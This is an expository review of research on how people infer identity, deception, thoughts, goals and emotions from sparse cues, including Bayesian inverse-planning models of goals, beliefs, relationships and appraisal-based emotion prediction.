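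Viewers can tell that the dots are a person much more easily than they can tell which person. Cutting and Kozlowski (1977), in *Recognizing Friends by Their Walk*, filmed six people who knew one another and asked them to name each walker. They were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Pollick, Kay and colleagues (2005), in *Gender Recognition From Point-Light Walkers*, combined 21 experiments on telling men from women. Viewers were right 66 per cent of the time when they saw the walker from the side and 71 per cent from other angles. Pollick and colleagues also calculated that an ideal observer using one geometrical property of the walk, which depends on the proportions of shoulders and hips, would be right about 79 per cent of the time. A formula could therefore outperform the average human viewer at this task without having a body, provided someone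 had given it the right measurements of men and women.

Viewers can recover some intentions from the dots too. In *Kinematic Specification of Dynamics as an Informational Basis for Person-and-Action Perception*, Runeson and Frykholm (1983) filmed people lifting a box while pretending it was heavier or lighter than it was. Viewers could distinguish the real weight from the one the lifter was trying to suggest. The weight is hard to fake because a heavy box forces the body to brace and lean in ways that a light one does not.

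There is some evidence that the viewer's own body helps. In *Recognizing People From Their Movement*, Loula, Prasad and colleagues (2005) showed people point-light films of themselves, their friends and strangers. Viewers recognised their own movements best, although people rarely watch themselves from the outside. They recognised friends better than chance, but not strangers. Loula and colleagues conclude that experience of moving and of watching others both contribute. The result supports the idea that having a similar body helps, at least in telling individuals apart, but the advantage for friends shows that people can also learn to recognise someone's movements by watching them.

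### Telling lies from truths

People are bad at spotting lies, which make no such demands on the body. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges, who had no special equipment or training. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They accepted 61 per cent of the true statements and caught 47 per cent of the lies. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, so the judges usually had more behaviour to judge from than the people who rated the teachers.

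Their accuracy, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.21, lower than the 0.31 found in 1992 from a much smaller set of deception studies. Silent video was nearly useless, with judges correct 50.5 per cent of the time. They did better with sound alone (53 per cent) or with sound and picture (54 per cent), and in direct comparisons they also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Police officers and judges in court are no better than anyone else at detecting lies, according to *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (2024).

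Levine (2018) reports that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Bond and DePaulo argue that this belief leads observers to disbelieve anyone who looks tormented, including honest people who fear that nobody will believe them. In silent videos, judges believed 54 per cent of the statements from speakers with no special reason to be convincing, but only 47 per cent from speakers with a strong reason. Observers' high agreement and low accuracy are what we should expect if they share a mistaken prior.

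A better prior might not help much, though, because no observer, human or otherwise, can extract information that isn't in the clip. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* cites an earlier review in which only a few of 158 possible cues were related to lying, and most of those only weakly. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, concluded that people fail to detect lies more because good cues are scarce than because they rely on bad ones. They also concluded that making liars behave more differently from honest people would improve detection more than teaching observers what to look for.

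Laboratory studies also make people's trust look more foolish than it is. In 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half of the statements were lies. An observer who believed everything would be right half the time in those groups, but 95 per cent of the time where one statement in twenty is a lie. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) addresses this problem by reanalysing the same data. A tendency to believe others is sensible in ordinary life, provided most of what people hear is true, but it leads to more mistakes when experimenters raise the proportion of lies without observers knowing.

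### Guessing what someone was thinking

The hardest of these tasks is to say what was going through a person's mind at a given moment. William Ickes and colleagues developed the standard test of this ability, which they call empathic accuracy. They film a person in conversation, then ask the person to watch the film, stop it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and write it down. Other people watch the film up to the same points and write down their guesses. Coders score how closely each guess matches the person's report.

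Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, filmed pairs of students arguing about which recent movies had been most influential. They selected 16 thoughts and feelings that six of these students reported, such as "Why am I doing this?" and "bored". Then 197 participants tried to guess them from either the full video, the sound, a transcript or the silent picture. Each guess could earn up to two points, and participants averaged 6.87 out of 32.

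Hall and Schmid Mast showed that this was reliably above zero, but someone who wrote "bored" every time without seeing any clip would also earn a few points. Comparing the versions is more informative. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues. Strangers can predict a teacher's evaluations from silent video because the teacher's manner lasts through the whole class and shows in every clip. They can learn little about a passing thought this way, since it may cause no visible movement.

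Visual cues are sometimes more useful than words. Hall and Schmid Mast mention an earlier test by Archer and Akert in which people answered factual questions about short scenes of real social behaviour, and the words did not make their answers more accurate. Which cues help depends on whether the answer shows in how people act towards each other or only in what they say.

Scores can be lower still. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) interviewed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and asked 326 White American students to infer the men's thoughts. The average score was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means a guess captured the gist completely. Cultural distance may have lowered the scores, but without a comparison group of Middle Eastern viewers we can't tell by how much.

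Students guessed the man's thoughts more accurately when they stuck closely to what he was saying, especially if he was saying what he thought. They also did better when their guesses matched common stereotypes of Middle Eastern men. Hodges and Kezer had predicted the opposite because they expected the stereotypes to be hostile and wrong. But many of the stereotypes they collected from other students were neutral or even positive, such as enjoying food and conversation with friends. An earlier study had found the same benefit from stereotypes about new mothers, for example that they are short of sleep and love their babies. People can know these things without being mothers, so this part of the prior can come from learning about a group.

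Knowing the person also helps. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who had already seen a speaker distinguished that person's lies from truths with 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for judges who had not. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes an experiment by Stinson and Ickes (1992) in which male friends inferred each other's thoughts better than male strangers did. Having similar dispositions did not explain the friends' advantage. But all the men had human bodies and human emotions, so the experiment could test only small differences in temperament.

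## Inverse planning: inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Goals are easier to infer from silent video than passing thoughts are, because people usually have to move to get what they want. Planning means finding actions that would achieve a goal, and inverse planning models how observers reverse that process to infer the goal from the actions they see.

An observer might have watched enough people in a familiar place to estimate how likely each action is under each goal, but in a new place they need a principle that applies anywhere. Baker and colleagues use a principle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that people expect an agent to choose the actions that achieve its desires most efficiently, given its beliefs. One-year-olds already seem to apply this principle of rational action when they watch moving circles.

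### From a goal to an action and back

The model begins with a set of goals the agent might have and a prior probability for each. It also needs a planner, a procedure for finding the route to a goal with the lowest total penalty. The modeller specifies where the agent can be, which moves it can make from there, where each move leads and what penalty it carries. The planner then calculates a value for every move, equal to minus the total penalty for making that move and taking the best route from there to the goal, so a move that leaves a long way to go has a low value.

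If agents always took the move with the highest value, a single step off the best route would rule a goal out for good. Real people stumble, hesitate and misjudge distances, so the model lets the agent choose imperfectly:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The agent could make any possible move, but it is more likely to make one with a higher value. The number β (beta) expresses how reliably the agent picks its best action, from moving at random when β = 0 to rarely making a mistake when β is very high. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this formula with estimated costs to infer goals and beliefs together. Finally, Bayes' rule inverts the model by combining the probabilities of the moves with the prior to give a probability for each goal.

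Suppose an agent stands on a line between goals A and B, which are equally likely before it moves, and can step one unit towards either. If it wants A, a step towards A leaves it two units closer to A than a step towards B would, so the value of that step is higher by 2 and the agent is e^(2β) times as likely to take it. By symmetry, a step towards A is also e^(2β) times as likely if the goal is A as if it is B.

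At β = 1, the agent takes the better step 88 per cent of the time, and each step towards A multiplies the odds on A by about 7.4. Two steps multiply them by about 55, which gives A a probability of 0.98. At β = 0.2, the agent takes the better step only 60 per cent of the time, and the same two steps give A a probability of 0.69; it would take ten to reach 0.98. So how much an observer can learn from a sparse cue depends on how reliable they think the agent is. Someone who assumes β = 1 when the agent's β is really 0.2 will be 98 per cent sure of A after two steps towards it, when they should be only 69 per cent sure.

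Researchers usually choose the β that makes the model best match their participants' answers, which gives the model some flexibility to fit the data. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) avoids this by fixing β at 0.5 in advance for all four experiments and using the same action costs that participants faced in the task. Values of β from different studies aren't directly comparable, because β depends on the units of cost. If we measured distance in half-steps, every cost would double, and β would have to halve to keep the same predictions.

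### Four ideas about goals, tested in a maze

Baker and colleagues' 2009 experiments used dots, described as intelligent aliens, on a grid 17 squares wide. The grid had goals marked A, B and C and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. An alien could stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Staying put or moving straight carried a penalty of 1, and moving diagonally carried a penalty of √2.

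The researchers compared four assumptions about what a goal is:

- **Fixed goal:** the alien pursues one goal until it gets there, and any detour is an error.
- **Changing goal:** after each move, there is some chance that the alien picks its goal afresh.
- **Subgoal:** the alien may have to visit another spot on the way to its final goal.
- **Latest move:** the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards. This is a shortcut that ignores the rest of the path.

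The first three correspond to the explanations for why the woman turned and ran: she was taking an erratic route, she had changed her mind, or she had an errand to finish. They can lead to different inferences about an agent on the line between A and B. Suppose the agent has β = 1 and takes two steps towards A and then one towards B. With a fixed goal, A still has a probability of 0.88, whereas under the latest-move rule B has 0.88. If the agent has a one in four chance of choosing its goal again after each step, B is slightly more likely, at 0.57.

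In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each goal was when the film paused partway along an alien's path. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach a goal by one or more routes and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers on trials not used to fit the model.

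| Assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the alien was simply heading for its goal. The two differed on a small set of trials in which the alien walked round the end of the wall although there was a gap in it, and its latest moves suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, using the route not taken as evidence about what the alien wanted: if it had been heading for B, it would have gone through the gap. The latest-move rule gave A and B about equal ratings because it used only the moves the alien had made.

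In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people thought the alien had switched goals along the way. The third experiment favoured the subgoal model. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, and under the changing-goal model a detour reflects a temporary change of goal that need not recur. People expected a detour to recur when it was long and when routes from different starting points all passed through the same spot. They did not expect it to recur when an obstacle explained the bend in the path.

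No single assumption about goals best matched people's judgments in every experiment, so a sceptic could say that the modellers just picked the best one for each. Baker and colleagues partly answer this objection by calculating, without using anyone's ratings, how well each assumption explained the aliens' movements. In each experiment, the assumption that explained the movements best also best matched people's judgments. People may therefore choose between kinds of goal based on the movements they see, which would mean they adjust part of the prior as they watch.

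### Adding sight and belief

In the maze models, the agent knows everything about its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

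People who watched an animation of this concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it behind the building, even though none appears on the screen. The other explanations fit his actions badly. If he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed when he found it. If he had liked Korean food best, he would not have walked past it. And if he had been sure the far spot was empty, he would have had no reason to look.

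The model reaches the same conclusion by inverting a longer chain. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then plans a route using those beliefs, with a small cost for each step and the same noisy choice as before. For a single action, the observer's inference is:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated beliefs, desires) × P(updated beliefs | percepts, initial beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(initial beliefs, desires, situation)

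"Percepts" are what the agent sees. The observer asks which combination of all these would have made the student's route likely.

Baker and colleagues compared this model with three rivals. In the first, the agent knows where every truck is. In the second, the agent doesn't care how far it walks. The third leaves out mental states and uses fitted weights to turn cues, such as movement towards a truck, directly into ratings. In the first experiment, 16 people rated what the agent wanted and what it had believed at the start, across 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw an agent's path but not the three food carts it was choosing between, and had to work out where the carts were.

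| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, although their predictions fell mostly into two tight clusters. The full model's 0.91 correlation with desire ratings came mostly from differences between the seven broad types of scenario, since people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. After controlling for type, the model's predictions were reliably related to people's belief ratings but not to their desire ratings.

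The motion-cue model did much worse on the harder test, in which the carts were hidden, despite having 48 weights to fit. Participants knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that either of the first two carts might be closed. One agent could see the north spot from the start, walked until it could see the west spot, then returned to the north. Participants couldn't see which cart was where, but from this path they overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. The agent would have left an open Burmese cart only to look for the Afghan one, and it would have gone on to check the east unless it had already found the Afghan cart closed.

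### Helping and hindering

An agent's goal can also concern another agent. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues define helping as valuing someone else's reward. The agent's reward is a number ρ times the reward it expects the other agent to get, minus the cost of its actions. A positive ρ makes it a helper and a negative ρ makes it a hinderer. Actions as different as pushing someone towards a flower, shifting a boulder out of their way and stepping aside all count as help if they raise the other's expected reward.

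Twenty adults watched a large agent and a small one move around a maze, and judged what the large one was trying to do. The inverse planning model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a rival model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. The gap was wider when the task was only to tell helping from hindering, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.44. The rival model also generalized poorly. When it was fitted to scenes without a moving boulder, its predictions correlated at only 0.42 with judgments of scenes that had one.

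People's judgments differed from the model's in one scene, where the small agent was already about to enter the room containing its goal when the large one nudged it a step closer. People took the nudge as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not evidence of helping, because the small agent would have got there anyway and the large one's effort was unnecessary. People seem to give credit for a gesture even when it makes little difference to the outcome.

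### One burrito, two people

Two people buy a burrito at a food truck and take turns biting into it. An ordinary inverse planner would infer that they wanted the burrito and that this was an easy way to eat it. Most onlookers would also conclude that they were a couple or close friends, and probably not colleagues. That conclusion requires knowing what behavior is acceptable between people who are close.

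Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, put this knowledge into the costs. They treat the pair as a single agent whose actions cost physical effort and also discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

I is the intimacy of a relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate. Risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, regardless of who they are. The exponent γ (gamma) controls how discomfort falls as intimacy grows. As an invented example, suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1. The discomfort is then 0.72 for two people with an intimacy of 0.1, and 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. The value of an action is the pair's desire for the food times how well the action satisfies it, minus effort and discomfort, with a fitted weight on each part.

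Across six experiments, 1,554 adults in the United States read short stories about pairs of people and gave ratings before and after learning what each pair did. In the first four experiments, the pair either went without a food, made an effort to divide it, such as fetching a knife, or ate from it together. Some participants knew the relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food. Others knew the desire and inferred the relationship. In four of the six experiments, they also judged how hard the more careful option would have been. The last two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a chapstick, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries.

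People weighed the possible causes against each other, as the model predicts. They took sharing as stronger evidence of appetite when the relationship was formal, because it took more appetite to outweigh the discomfort. They took biting from the same burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. The model's predictions correlated with people's average changes of opinion at 0.991 when the relationship was known, 0.987 when people had to infer it, and 0.988 in the experiments without food. Given how consistent participants' own answers were, the highest correlation possible was about 0.997. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the model still achieved a correlation of 0.977 on the others.

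Those correlations use averages over 16 stories, which hide a good deal of noise, and they are little help in judging whether a simpler model would do. Chen and colleagues tested two simpler models. One omits discomfort, like earlier inverse-planning models, and the other keeps only discomfort, as if vulnerable actions were direct signs of intimacy. The researchers compared the models by the logarithm of the probability each gave to a participant's answers on stories left out of the fitting. A lead of 0.08 means that the leading model gave those answers about 8 per cent more probability, and a lead of 4.5 means about 90 times as much.

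When people judged the relationship, the full model outperformed the one without discomfort by 2.2 to 4.5. When they judged desire, its lead was only 0.08 to 0.34, and in two of those three experiments the lead disappeared in the preregistered analysis. The discomfort-only model came within 0.08 of the full model when people judged only the relationship, and trailed it by 1.8 to 5.7 in the other experiments. Chen and colleagues had planned to use this measure as their main one but gave priority to the correlations, because the theory is about how inferences shift between conditions. That choice was reasonable, because the model without discomfort predicts nearly the same inference about desire for colleagues as for lovers, and people's inferences differed. But the strongest evidence for the discomfort term comes from judgments about relationships, which a model without the term cannot make.

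### What in the model is specifically human

The planner can model many kinds of tasks and agents. Baker and colleagues point out that the same framework can describe a game of golf, where every stroke adds 1 to a total the player tries to minimize, or a head chef's decisions about cooks and ovens. It would work equally well for a foraging crab if someone specified the crab's options and how much each one adds to the total.

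The modeller has to supply that content, and how human it is depends on the task. In the mazes, the goals were three letters, which the experimenters also pointed out to the participants. The cost was distance, which matters to anything that uses energy to move. The food-truck model adds food preferences and eyesight, but the student in it sees in every direction at once, so even his eyesight is not especially human. In the burrito scene, the costs come from how people feel about other people's saliva, and an observer who didn't know about those feelings would miss the most interesting thing about it.

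Observers also need to know what else the agent could have done. They can infer less about a couple from seeing them share a burrito if the truck was about to close and had only one left. In a maze, the alternatives are the neighbouring squares, but in everyday life they aren't listed. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model propose a few alternatives for each story and score every action for risk, effort and how well it satisfied the pair's goal.

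Resemblance is one way to get this knowledge. Someone who would hate to share a fork with their boss can use that reaction to judge how other people would feel. But the program got its risk scores from a system that has never eaten and had learned about people from text. This is evidence against the claim that such knowledge requires a similar body and similar emotions, but it does not refute the claim, because people wrote both the text and the formula in which intimacy reduces discomfort.

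Being human is not quite enough to read these cues either, because customs differ. All the participants lived in the United States, and the language model had instructions to answer like a regular American adult. In some communities, people eat from a common dish or discuss their salaries even in fairly formal relationships. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula may hold across cultures while the risk of each action varies. If so, a visitor with the same feelings about closeness could still misjudge how close two people are when they share a plate.

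### People can fit the model and still be wrong

All the correlations in these studies compare a model with people's judgments, so they are evidence about how people infer, not about whether people are right. If people share a mistaken assumption, a model that includes it will fit their judgments better than one that leaves it out.

The principle of rational action may be such an assumption. Baker and colleagues think it is roughly true of people walking towards food, which humans and their ancestors have done for a very long time. They also suggest that people may extend it to decisions that humans make badly, and that this could be why demonstrations of human irrationality are so striking. They can't tell from their data how observers cope with irrational behaviour, because they left out 5 of their 78 scenarios for being inconsistent with a rational agent.

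To be accurate about real people, an observer may therefore need a planner with human weaknesses. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built one for driving in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Keeping each object in mind takes mental effort for their simulated driver, so it plans with a simplified picture of the road, and habit affects what it leaves out. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would notice. If a car crosses an icy patch, the driver may have been careless, may not have minded skidding, or may not have thought about the ice, and an observer often can't tell which from the route alone. An observer who assumes that drivers take everything into account would consider only the first two explanations.

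Banerjee and colleagues could recover such habits from behaviour, but not from sparse cues. Their main test used 125 trips by each simulated driver, and even then they estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more reliably than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so dangerous that a driver inclined to overlook one will usually take it into account anyway, so the habit seldom shows. An observer who saw only one trip would have to know beforehand what drivers tend to miss.

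## How people infer emotions from faces, situations and inferred wants

People can infer how someone feels from the person's face or from the situation. An observer who knows what a person wanted and what they got can often work out the feeling without seeing the face.

### How closely faces go with feelings

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* recounts his finding that people from various Western and Eastern cultures largely agreed on which emotion word fits which face. He also read short emotional stories to Fore people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea, asked them to act as the person in the story, and filmed their faces. Thirty-four American students watched films of nine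 of these people and chose from six emotion words. Their answers matched the story 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 for sadness, 51 for anger and 46 for disgust, but only 27 for surprise and 18 for fear, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing.

If Ekman is right, people read faces well because they have inherited the same expressions, which would support the resemblance claim. But the Fore were posing, and a pose is evidence of how people think an emotion looks. Their faces may look different when they feel it.

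Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on posed and spontaneous faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They judge an expression such as a scowl partly by its reliability (how often angry people scowl) and its specificity (how rarely people scowl when they are not angry). Their main figures on reliability come from Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 people. The expected expression and the measured emotion had an average correlation of 0.31. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. Barrett and colleagues class rates between 20 and 39 per cent as weak evidence. Specificity is largely unknown because most studies don't report how often the face appeared without the emotion.

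Suppose a woman is angry a twentieth of the time, and scowls in 22 per cent of her angry moments and 5 per cent (an invented figure) of her other moments. When she scowls, the chance that she is angry is only about 19 per cent. But if an observer knows that someone has just insulted her, and puts the chance of anger at one half before seeing her face, the same scowl raises it to about 81 per cent.

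Smiles also depend on more than happiness. Psychologists have long taken the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

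Defenders of Ekman's basic-emotion view blame such variation on influences other than the emotion itself. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) lists several, including social rules about which feelings to show, efforts at self-control, differences in facial muscles and measurement errors. Babies are a useful test of the first two because they can't mask their feelings to suit other people. In one study in the review, experimenters held down an arm of each one-year-old to cause anger. Only 24 per cent made the facial movements expected for anger, while 54 per cent made those for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent made the fear face and 37 per cent the joy face.

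The evidence from babies' faces is inconclusive because the experimenters had to assume which emotion each event caused, and some babies may find a masked stranger funny. Studies of adults have a milder form of the same problem. No bodily measure identifies an emotion (in anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same), so researchers mostly rely on what people report feeling or on their own expectations of how an event will make people feel. Errors in those reports and expectations may account for some of the low reliability.

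The basic-emotion view has also changed. Two of its proponents, Keltner and Cordaro, deny that any set of facial movements matches an emotion one to one, and some researchers now propose more than 20 expressions that involve more than the face. The best recent evidence for their view is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to film clips. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the feelings those people reported. Self-reports are a better standard than the one in an earlier study of six million internet videos, where the system learned from labels that other people gave to the faces. Pocket's *facial expressions do not reveal emotions* criticises that earlier study for confusing movements with their meaning. Still, software can find links across 45,231 videos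 that are too weak to help someone who sees a face only once.

How much viewers agree about the emotion in a face also depends on how researchers ask. According to Barrett and colleagues, adults in industrialised countries agree moderately to strongly when they choose from a short list of emotion words, but only weakly to moderately when they supply their own. Ekman's photographs of the Fore of Papua New Guinea were labelled differently by Trobriand Islanders, who live in the same country, than by Ekman himself, even when the islanders chose from a list. They tend to see the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman associated with fear as a threat.

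### How much the situation adds

Faces can be least informative when feelings are strongest. In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) used photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. People could tell winners from losers when they saw the whole picture or only the body, but not when they saw only the face, and they rated the faces of both as unhappy. When the researchers put winners' faces on losers' bodies, viewers judged the emotion by the body.

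In *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons*, Chen and Whitney (2019) masked one person's face and body in each silent video. Viewers continuously rated how pleasant and how intense that person's feelings were, using only the surroundings and the other people in the scene. Their ratings were close to those of viewers who saw everything. The surroundings also added information that the face and body did not supply. Chen and Whitney used other viewers' ratings as the standard, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. Some of the clips came from feature films, whose makers arrange scenes to convey feelings.

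A single sentence about a person's situation can partly make up for a covered face. McCrackin and Ristic (2022), in *Emotional context can reduce the negative impact of face masks*, showed people happy and sad faces, some behind surgical masks. The masks made the emotions seem weaker and closer to neutral, but less so when viewers had first read that the person's cat had been lost or found.

Context also affects how people read faces made by skilled performers. In the study of professional actors, they posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes how volunteers then judged the faces to see how much these conveyed on their own. The volunteers' judgments changed when they also read the scenarios.

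### From what people wanted to what they feel

Viewers cannot get a feeling from a lost cat unless they assume that the owner wanted to keep it. Appraisal theory makes that assumption explicit. It holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate an event against what they wanted and expected, which explains why one event can please one person and upset another. An observer can use the theory to predict a feeling in three steps:

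1. Infer what the person wanted and expected.
2. Compare what happened with those wants and expectations, and with what could have happened instead.
3. Predict the emotions that usually go with that result.

An early model by Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) needed only the last two steps because it dealt with lotteries. It predicted observers' ratings of eight emotions from how much a player won, how far this was above or below the expected prize, and the absolute size of that difference. But lottery players make no choices that could reveal what they care about, and the model predicted the same feelings for everyone who had the same result.

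In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used the final round of *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of an audience, and usually both promise to split. The game is a one-shot version of the prisoner's dilemma in which stealing never earns less than splitting. Contestants still split about half the time, so they must care about something besides money.

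The model takes three inputs: the player's choice, the opponent's choice and the size of the pot. It assumes that a player values an outcome like this:

value = m × f(money won − money expected) − a × f(lead over the opponent) − b × f(gap behind the opponent)

The weights run from 0 to 1 and stand for how much the player wants money (m), dislikes taking more than a fair share (a) and dislikes being left with less than the other player (b). The function f is a logarithm that also handles losses, so a second $10,000 matters less than the first. The player averages this value over the opponent's two possible choices, weighting each by how likely it seems.

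Because the audience is watching, the model gives the player three more weights for reputation. Simulated players work out what viewers would conclude about m, a and b from each choice, and they prefer viewers to think they are not greedy, they are considerate and nobody can take advantage of them. Inverse planning then gives the weights and expectations that probably led to the player's choice.

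### A player who splits and is betrayed

Arthur and Bella are playing for $10,000. Arthur splits and Bella steals, so he gets nothing.

The model begins with Arthur's choice to split. Compared with a player who steals, he probably cares less about money, is more bothered by having an unfair advantage and is less bothered by ending up with less than the other player. He probably also wants people to see him as considerate, and he probably expected Bella to split, since simulated players seldom split unless they expect the other player to do the same. People who judged such players drew the same conclusions.

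Next come the appraisals. Suppose Arthur thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Bella would split. Leaving out his weights and the model's adjustments for large sums, the main comparisons are:

- **What he got:** he has no money and is $10,000 behind Bella.
- **What he expected:** on average, he expected to win $4,000 and to finish $2,000 behind.
- **If Bella had chosen differently:** he would have $5,000, and neither would be behind.
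- **If he had chosen differently:** he would still have nothing, but so would Bella, and the audience would think worse of him.

The full model calculates 19 such quantities, covering money, fairness and reputation. It weights each alternative by how likely it was. For example, the possibility of Bella splitting counts for more if Arthur believed her promise.

Houlihan and colleagues linked appraisals to emotions by having 554 people rate how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, then fitting a formula for each emotion to the ratings. The envy formula gives a higher value when a player ends up further behind than expected, and when the opponent's other choice would have prevented it. The model therefore predicts strong envy for Arthur, as do people, who also expect him to feel disappointment, contempt, and more surprise than after any other result. If Arthur had stolen too, he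 would still have won nothing, but people would expect him to feel less envy and more guilt.

Knowing more about a player changes the emotions people predict for him. Observers were told the job of a player who had chosen to split. They thought a software engineer cared more than a city councillor about not ending up with less than the other player. Both the observers and the model then predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if the other player stole.

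### How well the model matches observers

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model and two cut-down versions of it against predictions that another 1,512 people made about 20 players, each shown with a photograph and a short description. One version ignores what a player's choice reveals about their wants and expectations. The other still infers these, but predicts emotions only from the money won and how it compares with what the player expected. The scores below are a kind of correlation that also falls when predictions are too high or too low overall, so 1 means perfect agreement. The last column scores predictions of how a particular player's emotions would differ from those of a player without a description.

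| Model | All emotion ratings | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Ignores what the choice reveals | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The simpler versions do fairly well in the first column, since much of the pattern is that winners are happy and losers are not. But the version that ignores the player's choice cannot predict surprise, and the money-only version mostly misses envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. The money-only version also gets joy wrong, because people expected a player who split the pot and took half to be about as joyful as one who stole the same pot and took it all. Rebecca Saxe, the senior author, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that in this game the model learned to associate great joy with getting what you want fairly.

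The simpler versions had one advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tuned each of them separately for the two columns but used the same settings of the full model for both. However, they compared the full model only with these simpler versions, so the same news article overstates the result by calling the model much better than any previous one.

The model also relied on people for part of the first step, because it could not work out what a software engineer wants from a job title and a photograph. It started from another group of observers' ratings of how much each player cared about money, fairness and reputation, given what the player chose. The scores are therefore mainly evidence about the later steps, from wants and expectations to emotions.

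### Predicting the observers or the player

Houlihan and colleagues modelled people's intuitive theory of emotion but did not test whether it is right about players like Arthur. Their data would not have allowed it, because they created 640 games by combining each of the 20 players with all four results and eight pot sizes. Nearly all of these games never took place, so nobody could have asked the players how they felt about them.

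Scherer and Meuleman (2013) studied real feelings, using people's ratings of about 6,000 events in their own lives on 25 appraisals, such as how unexpected an event was. From these ratings alone, a program correctly picked which of 14 emotion words the person had chosen for 51 per cent of the events. Guessing would give 7 per cent if the words were equally common. So appraisals reveal a good deal about what people feel, but an observer would probably do worse than the program, because the observer would have to guess the appraisals rather than get them from the person. People may also adjust their memory of an event to fit the word they have chosen, which would make the program look better than it is.

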